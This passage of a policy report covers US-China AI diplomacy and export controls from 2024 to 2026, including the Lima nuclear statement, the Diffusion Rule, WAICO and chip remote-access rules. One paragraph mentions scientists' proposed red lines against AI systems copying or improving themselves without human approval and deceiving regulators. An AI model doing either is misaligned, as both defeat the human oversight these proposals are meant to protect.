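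Each government published the sentence in its own account of the meeting, but the leaders did not sign a document. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) adds that both leaders wanted to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". China's main account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), leaves this out, but a ministry spokesperson included it in a second account the same day.

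The nuclear sentence covers only the decision to fire, not the information that leads to it. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An AI system could make the same mistake today and present it so convincingly that a president with a few minutes to respond ordered a launch. A human would still have made the decision, so nobody would have broken the Lima statement. The 2022 promise by the three Western powers also covered actions critical to "informing and executing" the decision.

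The statement also leaves both countries free to use AI to choose nuclear targets or guide a missile after launch. It does not cover conventional weapons, although an AI-directed conventional attack on radars or command posts could start a nuclear war if the other side thought its nuclear forces were the target.

Neither country seems to have given up anything it wanted. The United States had already made a broader promise, and a month before Lima, Biden had signed a memorandum barring the use of AI to get around existing launch procedures (Nover, 2024, *China says no to AI-powered nukes*). Chinese leaders keep tight control of their nuclear forces and had no obvious reason to let a computer decide whether to use them. Sullivan said he saw no imminent risk of anyone doing so. In the two-country game, this rule belongs in the first table because neither side gains by breaking it.

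The statement still took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan explains that Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so agreeing would set China apart from Russia. Beijing may therefore have made a small diplomatic concession, though not a military one. A negotiation that long must also have begun before the Geneva dialogue, although AI Safety in China credits that dialogue with producing the statement.

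No outsider can check whether either country complies. An inspector would have to examine the software that connects warning systems, leaders and missiles. This software is among both governments' most closely guarded secrets, partly because an enemy who understood it might be able to disable it. A programmer could also change it the day after the inspection. Watching an exercise would not be enough either, because an officer who approves all of a computer's recommendations without thinking looks much the same as one who considers each of them.

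This matters little while neither government wants to automate the decision. It would matter more if one of them came to fear a surprise attack that could kill its leaders. The Soviet Union had that fear during the Cold War, and considered a fully automatic retaliation system before building one that left the launch to surviving officers. A government with the same fear would have a reason to break the Lima statement, and its rival would have no way of knowing if it did.

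Sullivan answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether Trump had promised to keep the agreement. The two governments discussed human control of military decisions again in 2026.

### Scientists and former officials

American and Chinese experts had been meeting privately for years. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2 if no serving officials take part and Track 1.5 if some do. Camp and Bachman cite a count of eight such US-China dialogues on AI between 2022 and early 2024, two of them on frontier AI safety. One group met in Thailand at about the same time as the officials met in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes its members as influential experts with close government ties.

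The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run the longest-lasting of these dialogues, on AI and national security, since 2019. They are publishing a glossary of AI terms in stages, so that people from the two countries can tell when they mean the same thing. Most such groups are made up mainly of foreign-policy and military specialists. *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* (Xu and Sun, 2024) argues for closer collaboration that includes people outside government.

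Computer scientists lead the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose organisers include Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. The participants first met at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023. They met again in Beijing in March 2024 and proposed red lines under which no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks or deceive regulators. The proposed ban on self-improvement comes close to a capability limit, and neither government adopted it.

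There is little public evidence that any of these groups changed an official position. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says that its dialogue lets experts test ideas before governments have settled their views, which is plausible but comes from the organisers. Sullivan calls such meetings valuable but no substitute for official talks. In February 2024, a month before the scientists met in Beijing and set out their red lines, a Chinese standards body mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a standard. The red lines may therefore not explain why the same body's safety framework, published that September, listed the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

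## The AI Diffusion Rule and the rival programmes for world AI rules

In January 2025, two months after the Lima statement, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy, required buyers to secure them, and prohibited certain uses. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May and set out to sell more American AI with fewer conditions. China was already offering developing countries free models and training, and in July 2026 it launched an international organisation for AI. Each government wants foreign users partly because it expects them to adopt its rules along with its technology.

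### Three tiers of countries

BIS released the Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warned that powerful AI could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails".

The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan, whose companies could buy chips almost freely. The bottom tier included China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes, and BIS would normally refuse to license sales to them. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* has the full list of bottom-tier countries. Every other country was in the middle tier. *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports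 Crackdown Remains* (Crouse, 2025) lists India, Switzerland and Mexico among those that faced a cap.

BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), the score it had used for single chips since 2023. The regulation, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), gave each middle-tier country 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so India could have bought

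790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 H100s.

India's allowance covered half as many chips as Elon Musk's company xAI had put into one data centre in Memphis in 2024. Switzerland had the same allowance as India, which has about 160 times as many people. Newer chips with twice the total processing performance (TPP) would have used up the allowance twice as fast.

Indian buyers would also have had other routes, shown here in H100s:

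| Route | Limit in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, no licence needed | 26.9 million a year for each buyer | about 1,700 a year |
| Ordinary licences | 790 million for the whole country | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licences, if India gave the US government security assurances | up to 1.58 billion for the whole country | 100,000 |
| An Indian data-centre company that BIS had approved | 633 million for each company in early 2025, rising to 5.06 billion in 2027 | 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
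| An approved company from the United States or another top-tier country | 7 percent of the company's own computing power | depends on the company |

Small orders and purchases by approved companies did not count towards the national cap of 50,000. A large Indian company could therefore have bought several times that number by itself if it met the American conditions and India had an arrangement with Washington. The caps mainly restricted buyers who would not accept those conditions.

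### What buyers had to promise

An approved company had to follow American government standards for computer security. It needed a 24-hour guard patrol or an alarm system with a fifteen-minute response, and its server rooms could not have windows. It had to vet its staff, stop depending on advanced chips and network equipment from China, and send BIS a count of its chips twice a year. A company from a middle-tier country also had to explain how it could prove that its chips had not left the country. One way was to time a signal between a chip and a secure server nearby. A quick reply shows that the chip is close, because no signal travels faster than light.

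The company also had to make sure that nobody used its chips to develop weapons of mass destruction, to help the armed forces or intelligence services of bottom-tier countries, or to carry out censorship or unlawful surveillance. If it failed, it could lose its approval and further supplies. These terms were rules on misuse, although Washington wrote them alone and made them a condition of sale.

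Without BIS approval, the company also could not train the most powerful kind of closed model outside the top tier of countries, or rent chips to companies from other countries for that purpose. This would have limited how capable AI models could be in most of the world, but BIS did not apply the limit to American companies at home.

### The first controls on model weights

The rule would also have imposed the first American export controls on AI model weights, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The controls would have covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, more than almost any developer had used by then. Anyone sending such weights abroad would have needed a licence. BIS would normally have refused to license exports to recipients from outside the top tier, so an Indian company would have been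 treated much like a Chinese one. Indian customers could still have used the models over the internet.

BIS extended the control to weights produced abroad if the developer had trained the model on chips under American controls. Nearly every frontier developer outside China used such chips.

The chip caps alone would not have kept middle-tier countries below the training threshold. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and in a large training run it might achieve 40 percent of that. At that speed, India's ordinary allowance of 50,000 H100s would complete 10²⁶ operations in about two months, enough to train a model of the controlled size, if one project could have used all of them.

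BIS exempted all open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best open one, since there was little point in restricting a capability that anyone could download. But this gave foreign developers some influence over an American control, because each time a company such as DeepSeek released a more capable open model, BIS would have had to exempt more closed ones.

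### The objections and the withdrawal

Kharon, which analyses trade and sanctions risks, singles out Nvidia among the AI companies that opposed the rule. Oracle, which rents out data centres around the world, also objected. Microsoft argued in February 2025 that the caps would drive customers in the middle tier to Chinese suppliers. Anthropic, which sells access to models rather than chips, supported the rule and asked the new administration to tighten parts of it.

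The European Commission complained because only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland and Portugal, both members of NATO, were in the middle tier. Companies in the EU can normally move goods freely between member countries, but the rule would have put a licensing border between Germany and Poland.

Microsoft's warning was weaker for chips than for models. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to customers in China. A middle-tier country that wanted 50,000 advanced chips therefore had almost nowhere else to buy them, though it could easily switch to a Chinese open-weight model. American companies still worried that China might export chips in later years.

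The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau promised a replacement and, on the same day, warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

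The misuse conditions disappeared along with the caps, though the objections had mostly been about quantities, paperwork and status. Washington could have dropped the limits on chips and kept the ban on using them for repression, but it negotiated country by country instead. Trump was in Saudi Arabia on the day of the announcement, and later that week he and the leaders of the United Arab Emirates presented plans for a huge data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi.

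### Selling complete American AI systems

Two months later the White House published its AI Action Plan, subtitled "Winning the Race". The plan told the Commerce and State departments to help industry offer allies "secure, full-stack AI export packages", as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. A full stack includes everything a customer needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The plan also criticised the United Nations and other international bodies for promoting burdensome rules and for letting Chinese companies influence technical standards.

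Trump ordered the export programme on 23 July 2025, the day the plan came out, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October. According to the law firm Baker Botts in *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*, the programme is meant to extend American leadership and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Werbach quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who described the aim as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American models running on American hardware all over the world". A token is a word or piece of a word that a model reads or writes, so Krishnan was measuring success by volume of use. According to Werbach, Washington now uses "American AI" to mean AI that runs on American chips and models, whoever the customer is, and the term no longer depends on a partner's promises about how to use it.

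The International Trade Administration set out the detailed terms in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Groups of companies could propose packages with five layers: hardware, data, models, security and applications. The government would promote the chosen packages to foreign buyers, prioritise their licence applications and direct the groups towards public finance, but it did not guarantee licences or money.

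Most of the conditions concern who makes the package. At least 51 percent of the hardware's value should normally be American. Companies from China and other "countries of concern" cannot join a group or work for it as subcontractors, and the package cannot include open-weight models that these companies developed. A foreign company can supply most of the hardware or a closed model only in exceptional cases, and only for a package sold in its own country. An Indian developer's closed model could therefore go into a package for India but not into one for Kenya. An open-weight model from India could go into either, as long as an American company deployed, secured and supported it.

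Applicants must describe how they will protect the systems from intruders and which cybersecurity standards they will follow. They must also identify any customers or uses that might raise problems under export law, and officials consider these when choosing proposals. But neither the required contents of a proposal nor the selection criteria include anything like the Diffusion Rule's ban on censorship and unlawful surveillance. General export law still forbids helping a foreign weapons programme. Beyond that, a buyer's obligations depend mostly on its contract and on the model developer's terms of use, which the developer can enforce for a closed model but hardly at all for an open one.

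### China's plan and its offer to developing countries

China's premier, Li Qiang, presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan was released. Policy Circle's *China’s AI strategy is built for the world beyond America* highlights the Chinese plan's calls for wider access to infrastructure, open-source technology and training. On safety, the plan proposes systems for testing AI, sharing information about threats, and tracing AI services to prevent abuse. It does not specify any prohibited uses or set a deadline.

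China's earlier Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, is more specific about misuse. It called on countries to stop terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs from using AI for malicious purposes. Both Washington and Beijing would gain from a rule of that kind. The initiative also opposed technological barriers and the use of AI to interfere in other countries' affairs, both of which sound like complaints about the United States.

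*China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026) describes Beijing's diplomacy as shifting from building infrastructure and promoting the technical standards that come with it to rewriting the norms and institutions of AI governance. Beijing has also continued to offer practical help. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years. This is a modest number, an average of about seven places a year for each of the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN.

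Open-weight models are the more valuable part of the offer. A ministry in Kenya can download one of Alibaba's Qwen models, run it on its own computers and adapt it to Swahili without asking permission. Because the model runs on the ministry's computers, neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government can switch it off later or stop the ministry from misusing it. That independence is attractive to countries that have watched Washington cut off Huawei and ZTE.

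### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

Li proposed WAICO at the same conference in 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts ten African and twelve Asian countries among the signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and warning against leaving AI to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

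*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese technical standards, lists eight countries that joined soon afterwards, including Iran and Vietnam. None of the 37 countries on its list was in the top tier of the Diffusion Rule, and about three-quarters were in the middle tier. This shows that the two governments were competing for largely the same countries, but not that the rule pushed those countries towards China. Companies never had to comply with the rule, and many of the countries were already close to Beijing. India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list.

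WAICO has a Council of its members, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out (Magliveras, 2026). The Council needs two-thirds of the members for a meeting and tries to decide by consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can pass a decision. With 29 members, a meeting of 20 could pass one with 14 votes, though Magliveras, a professor of international law, calculates 13. Any country may apply to join, and a member can leave with a year's notice. WAICO's money comes from members' contributions, project fees and, if the Council approves, gifts from companies and individuals.

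The organisation may coordinate its members' AI strategies, rules and technical standards, match countries that need AI with suppliers, and encourage open-source development. Magliveras thinks it could eventually produce binding principles, but mentions no power to inspect or punish members. The organisation's remit covers only civilian AI, which excludes military hacking and autonomous weapons.

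The agreement contains little about misuse. One of its four purposes is to deal with AI's risks together and promote safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy systems. The three priorities that SESEC gives for its work are training and access for developing countries, matching supply with demand, and support for the UN, none of which is about misuse. A government can join without promising to prevent any particular use of AI, so the number of members is better evidence of demand for Chinese help than of agreement with Chinese rules.

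China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first to ratify, and there were 38 founding members by then, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The agreement needs only three ratifications to enter into force. Magliveras warns that if few others ratify, WAICO could begin as little more than an arrangement between two or three governments.

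PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts an open Chinese path focused on development with an American one based on export controls. That description of the United States was fairer in January 2025 than in 2026, when Washington put at least as much effort into promoting exports to countries outside the bottom tier as into restricting them. China also withholds some of its own technology.

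### Disputes at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026. Neither can make binding rules, and Magliveras says no country has begun talks on a UN treaty. Washington opposed even these non-binding efforts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected any central control of AI by international bodies. In February 2026 only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the panel's members.

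The United States still supported at least one international rule on misuse. In his speech to the General Assembly in September 2025, Trump said his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had inspections, by using an AI system to check compliance. This would support a ban on a dangerous use without limiting AI itself.

Trump told the General Assembly a year later that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days after that, before meeting Xi in Washington, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, quotes his explanation: "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" The Department of Justice can prosecute people who misuse AI, but only after the harm, and it has little hope of arresting a hacker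 who stays in China. Within hours Xi stood beside Trump at the White House and spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Roytburg points out that Trump's Treasury secretary had just proposed a channel for warning China of serious incidents, so the public speeches are a poor guide to what the administration would accept in private.

The day before, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the Security Council for shared rules. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, responded by warning that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg reads this as criticism of American chip controls, and perhaps also of any system that would favour a few closed models over open ones. China once raised a similar objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

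Pakistan's objection is strong against rules on who may have chips or model weights, but it hardly affects a rule on use. A ban on helping anyone make a biological weapon would not deny Pakistan anything it openly wants, and its foreign minister told the same meeting that humans must keep control of AI. A global misuse rule probably has a better chance if it forbids the same acts everywhere and does not regulate access to technology.

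Xi and Trump repeated their positions on 19 November 2026, when Asia-Pacific leaders met in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could "control or stifle" AI, while Xi asked the two countries to work together to prevent security risks. China's account says Trump also called for cooperation, but it mentions no safety measure that the two leaders agreed on.

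Ten days earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a French initiative. The countries included France and Canada, and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing of models "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Most other countries stayed out too, so the two rivals may simply have had little interest in a French text. The promises would have required very little of either government. The signatures also show that American companies will accept commitments abroad that their own government has not made.

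On 23 November Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). Trump had rejected a very similar idea four days earlier. The General Assembly could adopt a framework without American support, but its resolutions are not binding, and most of the leading developers are American.

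### Have rules followed the technology?

The best example of a sale that carried rules with it predates the Diffusion Rule. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 had agreed to remove Huawei equipment from its systems, and the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding assurances about security and responsible use. G42 complied because it would need more American chips later, and Washington could refuse to license them. Its main known concession was giving up Chinese technology, and there is much less public evidence that the deal changed how anyone in the Emirates uses AI.

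Chinese models spread rules differently, through their training. Developers train them to satisfy Chinese censors, and some of the resulting behaviour remains when a foreigner downloads the weights. In September 2025 CAISI, the American testing office, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models it tested. But users can remove this behaviour, and the developer cannot respond by withholding later shipments, because they already have the weights. Early in 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions about subjects that China censors, and published the result.

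Some countries that buy from one side also join the other's institutions. In October 2025 Trump signed trade deals with Malaysia, Thailand, Cambodia and Vietnam, partly to secure minerals for AI hardware, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership*. Nine months later Malaysia and Cambodia became founding members of WAICO, and Vietnam joined soon after.

When such countries write AI laws, they often look to the European Union. Kazakhstan and Vietnam, both now members of WAICO, each passed a law in late 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. Although Europe sells few frontier models, its rules spread, partly because foreign companies want European customers and partly because the EU had a complete law ready to copy while Washington was telling other countries not to regulate AI at all.

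The United States and China have so far attached few rules to the AI technology they sell abroad, and hardly any on misuse. The United States has more power to impose conditions than China does, because customers keep needing its chips and closed models, but since May 2025 it has mostly used that power to exclude Chinese technology. One reason there are so few rules is that a seller that insists on conditions risks losing customers to a rival that doesn't. This risk would be much smaller if both countries' suppliers set the same condition. For example, if both refused to serve any customer who used AI to develop biological weapons, neither would lose that customer to the other. China could not enforce such a condition on open weights that people had already downloaded, but it could apply it to cloud services, data centres and training courses.

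## Chip sales, remote computing and Chinese counter-controls, 2025 to 2026

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the Trump administration tightened some chip controls on China and relaxed others in return for rare earths and money. Beijing began bargaining with its own export controls and rejected some of the chips Washington offered. The published terms of these deals contain no promise from either government about AI misuse.

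### The H20 and rare-earth magnets

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, a less powerful chip it had designed for China, because a Chinese buyer might use it in a supercomputer. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and orders. The same month, China responded to Trump's new tariffs by requiring licences to export seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. These metals are used in electric motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply. Within weeks, some car factories outside China stopped production because they lacked magnets.

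In July the administration said it would license the H20 after all. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the chip was part of the trade deal on magnets, and Bessent called the restriction "a negotiating chip". Lutnick also argued that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best product and that selling it would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Still, the administration had restricted the chip on security grounds and then used the restriction to settle a trade dispute.

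In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales. Trump said he had asked for 20 percent. The agreement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. There was also little revenue to share. Chinese regulators had summoned Nvidia in July over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s in the three months to October 2025, and 15 percent of that is about $7.5 million.

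### The Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, extending the Entity List's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*, by the Chinese trade scholar Cui, begins with this rule and then covers Beijing's response ten days later.

Beijing responded with controls on rare earths, battery materials and very hard industrial materials. Some covered goods made outside China with Chinese materials or technology, and Mayer Brown's *PRC Announces New Export Controls on Rare Earth and Battery Materials* (2025) compares them to the American rules on foreign-made products. A foreign company would have needed a Chinese licence to ship certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. Chinese officials would also have decided case by case whether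 to allow exports to makers of advanced chips and developers of AI with potential military uses. Beijing was claiming authority over suppliers to the American AI industry, much as BIS had over TSMC.

Trump threatened an extra 100 percent tariff, then met Xi in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed a truce. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its October controls. According to Squire Patton Boggs, China also promised general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users, which largely undid controls dating from 2023. The truce was still in place a week after the suspension was due to end, when *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) described a "fragile truce on trade".

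Chinese pressure had forced the United States to back down on an export control in about a month. But the thresholds for AI chips did not change, and Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell, the generation of chips Nvidia was then selling to its best customers.

### The H200 offer

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20, and more memory than the H100. Blackwell and later chips remained off limits.

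In January 2026, BIS moved applications for H200-class chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the main conditions are that the seller certifies that American customers have enough supply, an independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips, and there are checks on customers and on remote use. The testing requirement also solved a legal problem, because chips made in Taiwan now had to pass through the United States on the way to China, which let Trump collect the government's 25 percent as an import tariff instead of a tax on exports.

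The checks on customers came closer to a misuse rule than anything else in these deals. They bound the companies that bought the chips, but the Chinese government made no commitments.

Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China because Beijing wanted its companies to spend their money on Chinese chips. Reuters reported in May that Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, but that Nvidia had not delivered any. Beijing could be selective partly because Chinese developers could also use American chips in data centres abroad, and those chips were often newer than the H200.

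### Using chips without importing them

Suppose a Chinese developer wants to train a model on Blackwell chips. A data-centre company in Malaysia buys servers containing them, which it could usually do without an American licence before November 2026. The developer rents part of the data centre. Its engineers log in from Beijing, load their software and training data, and start the training run. When the run ends, they copy the model's weights to China, while the chips stay in Malaysia.

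The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases of hard drives holding 4.8 million gigabytes in total, an amount of data that is slow to send over the internet. They planned to train a model there and take the results home.

American law controlled the shipment of advanced chips but not remote access to them. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia processor could still rent time on one in another country, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

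Some Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries. BIS had required licences for such purchases since 2023, but in January 2025 it moved the requirement into the regulations created by the AI Diffusion Rule. Four months later it announced that it would not enforce that rule, so companies could argue that the licence requirement no longer applied. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia may have acquired Blackwell chips in this period. On 31 May 2026 BIS declared that the requirement had been in force all along. According to Hogan Lovells, BIS let data centres keep using chips they might have received without a proper licence, until further notice.

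### The remote-access rule

BIS announced a rule on renting on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and it took effect on the day of the meeting. The rule does not ban logging in. It puts the duty on whoever ships or transfers the chips, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains:

1. The seller has to find out who will use the data centre. A licence is necessary if the seller knows that the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo.
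2. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total. That is about 760 H100s.
3. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by spreading a job across linked sites.
4. The duty continues after the sale. An operator that starts with Japanese customers and later takes on a large Chinese one needs a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export.

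Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what an online shop displays, because they do not pose the same threat. Sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is, because BIS sees a high risk of chips being passed on from there. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly.

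The table applies these terms to some invented cases, assuming no other Chinese customers.

| Case | TPP for Chinese companies | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s in one Japanese data centre | 11.1 million | No |
| 1,000 H100s in one Japanese data centre | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 500 H100s in each of two linked Japanese centres | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 500 H100s in each of two unconnected Japanese centres | 7.9 million each | No |
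| 1,000 H100s in Japan, used only for a shop's recommendations | 15.8 million | No |
| 1,000 H100s shipped to a Malaysian-owned company | None | Yes |
| 1,000 H100s in a data centre in the United States | 15.8 million | No |

*No Red Flags*, an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026). This is a large gap in export controls, which do not apply because the chips have not left the country.

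The threshold also allows modest training runs. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, with a combined TPP of about 32 million, took roughly two months to train V3. With 750 such chips, just under the threshold, the same job would take about five months. The largest models of 2026 need far more computing power than V3 did, so the rule would slow work on them much more.

BIS says the rule is meant to address misuse by states, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and disinformation. But the only harmless work it exempts is recommender systems, so a Chinese hospital group that rented enough chips to study cancer would need a licence. The rule also applies whether or not a developer's models refuse dangerous requests. Its effect is closer to a capability limit that one country imposes on another, although BIS reviews licence applications case by case and could attach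 safety conditions.

China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from what Trump and Xi had agreed, and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

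Domestic politics explain the timing better than an attempt to gain an advantage at the Shenzhen meeting. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* shows that officials were already preparing the rule in the summer. By November the Commerce Department was being criticized for letting chips reach China, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had just resigned, though only briefly, over ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company in the smuggling investigation. Days before the announcement, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

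The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) unusually credits the rule's text to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to BIS itself. The Treasury was therefore drafting chip restrictions on China while its secretary, Bessent, promoted the AI dialogue with Beijing.

### Chip bills in Congress

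Many members of Congress want tougher controls, written into law so that a president cannot trade them away. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export controls to remote use, which could also let BIS cover data centres in the United States. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, but the Senate has not. Tang describes other Senate proposals, including one to let Congress review licences for advanced AI chips going to China. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies to adopt American limits on chipmaking equipment.

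Congress considered giving American buyers first claim on advanced chips but left the proposal out of the annual defence bill in December 2025. A year later, The Washington Sun reported that lawmakers were again considering chip controls for the defence bill and were waiting for Trump's approval.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

Beijing was meanwhile moving to restrict exports of its own AI. In July 2026 it was consulting Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu on tighter controls, according to the OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026). On 16 October, three weeks after Xi's visit to Washington, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to a national list of exports that are banned or require permission.

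China's draft export controls would ban exports of 14 technologies across all fields and restrict another 26. The banned items include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve the armed forces, central government functions or critical infrastructure (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) also lists chip design and large computing clusters among the draft's targets.

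The controls would cover a Chinese company that installed a restricted model on servers abroad, but not one that let foreigners use the same model through a website, an app or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would also be exempt, and that open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The public had until 15 November to comment. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) notes that since 16 October, before the list was final, companies have had to register some transfers in advance.

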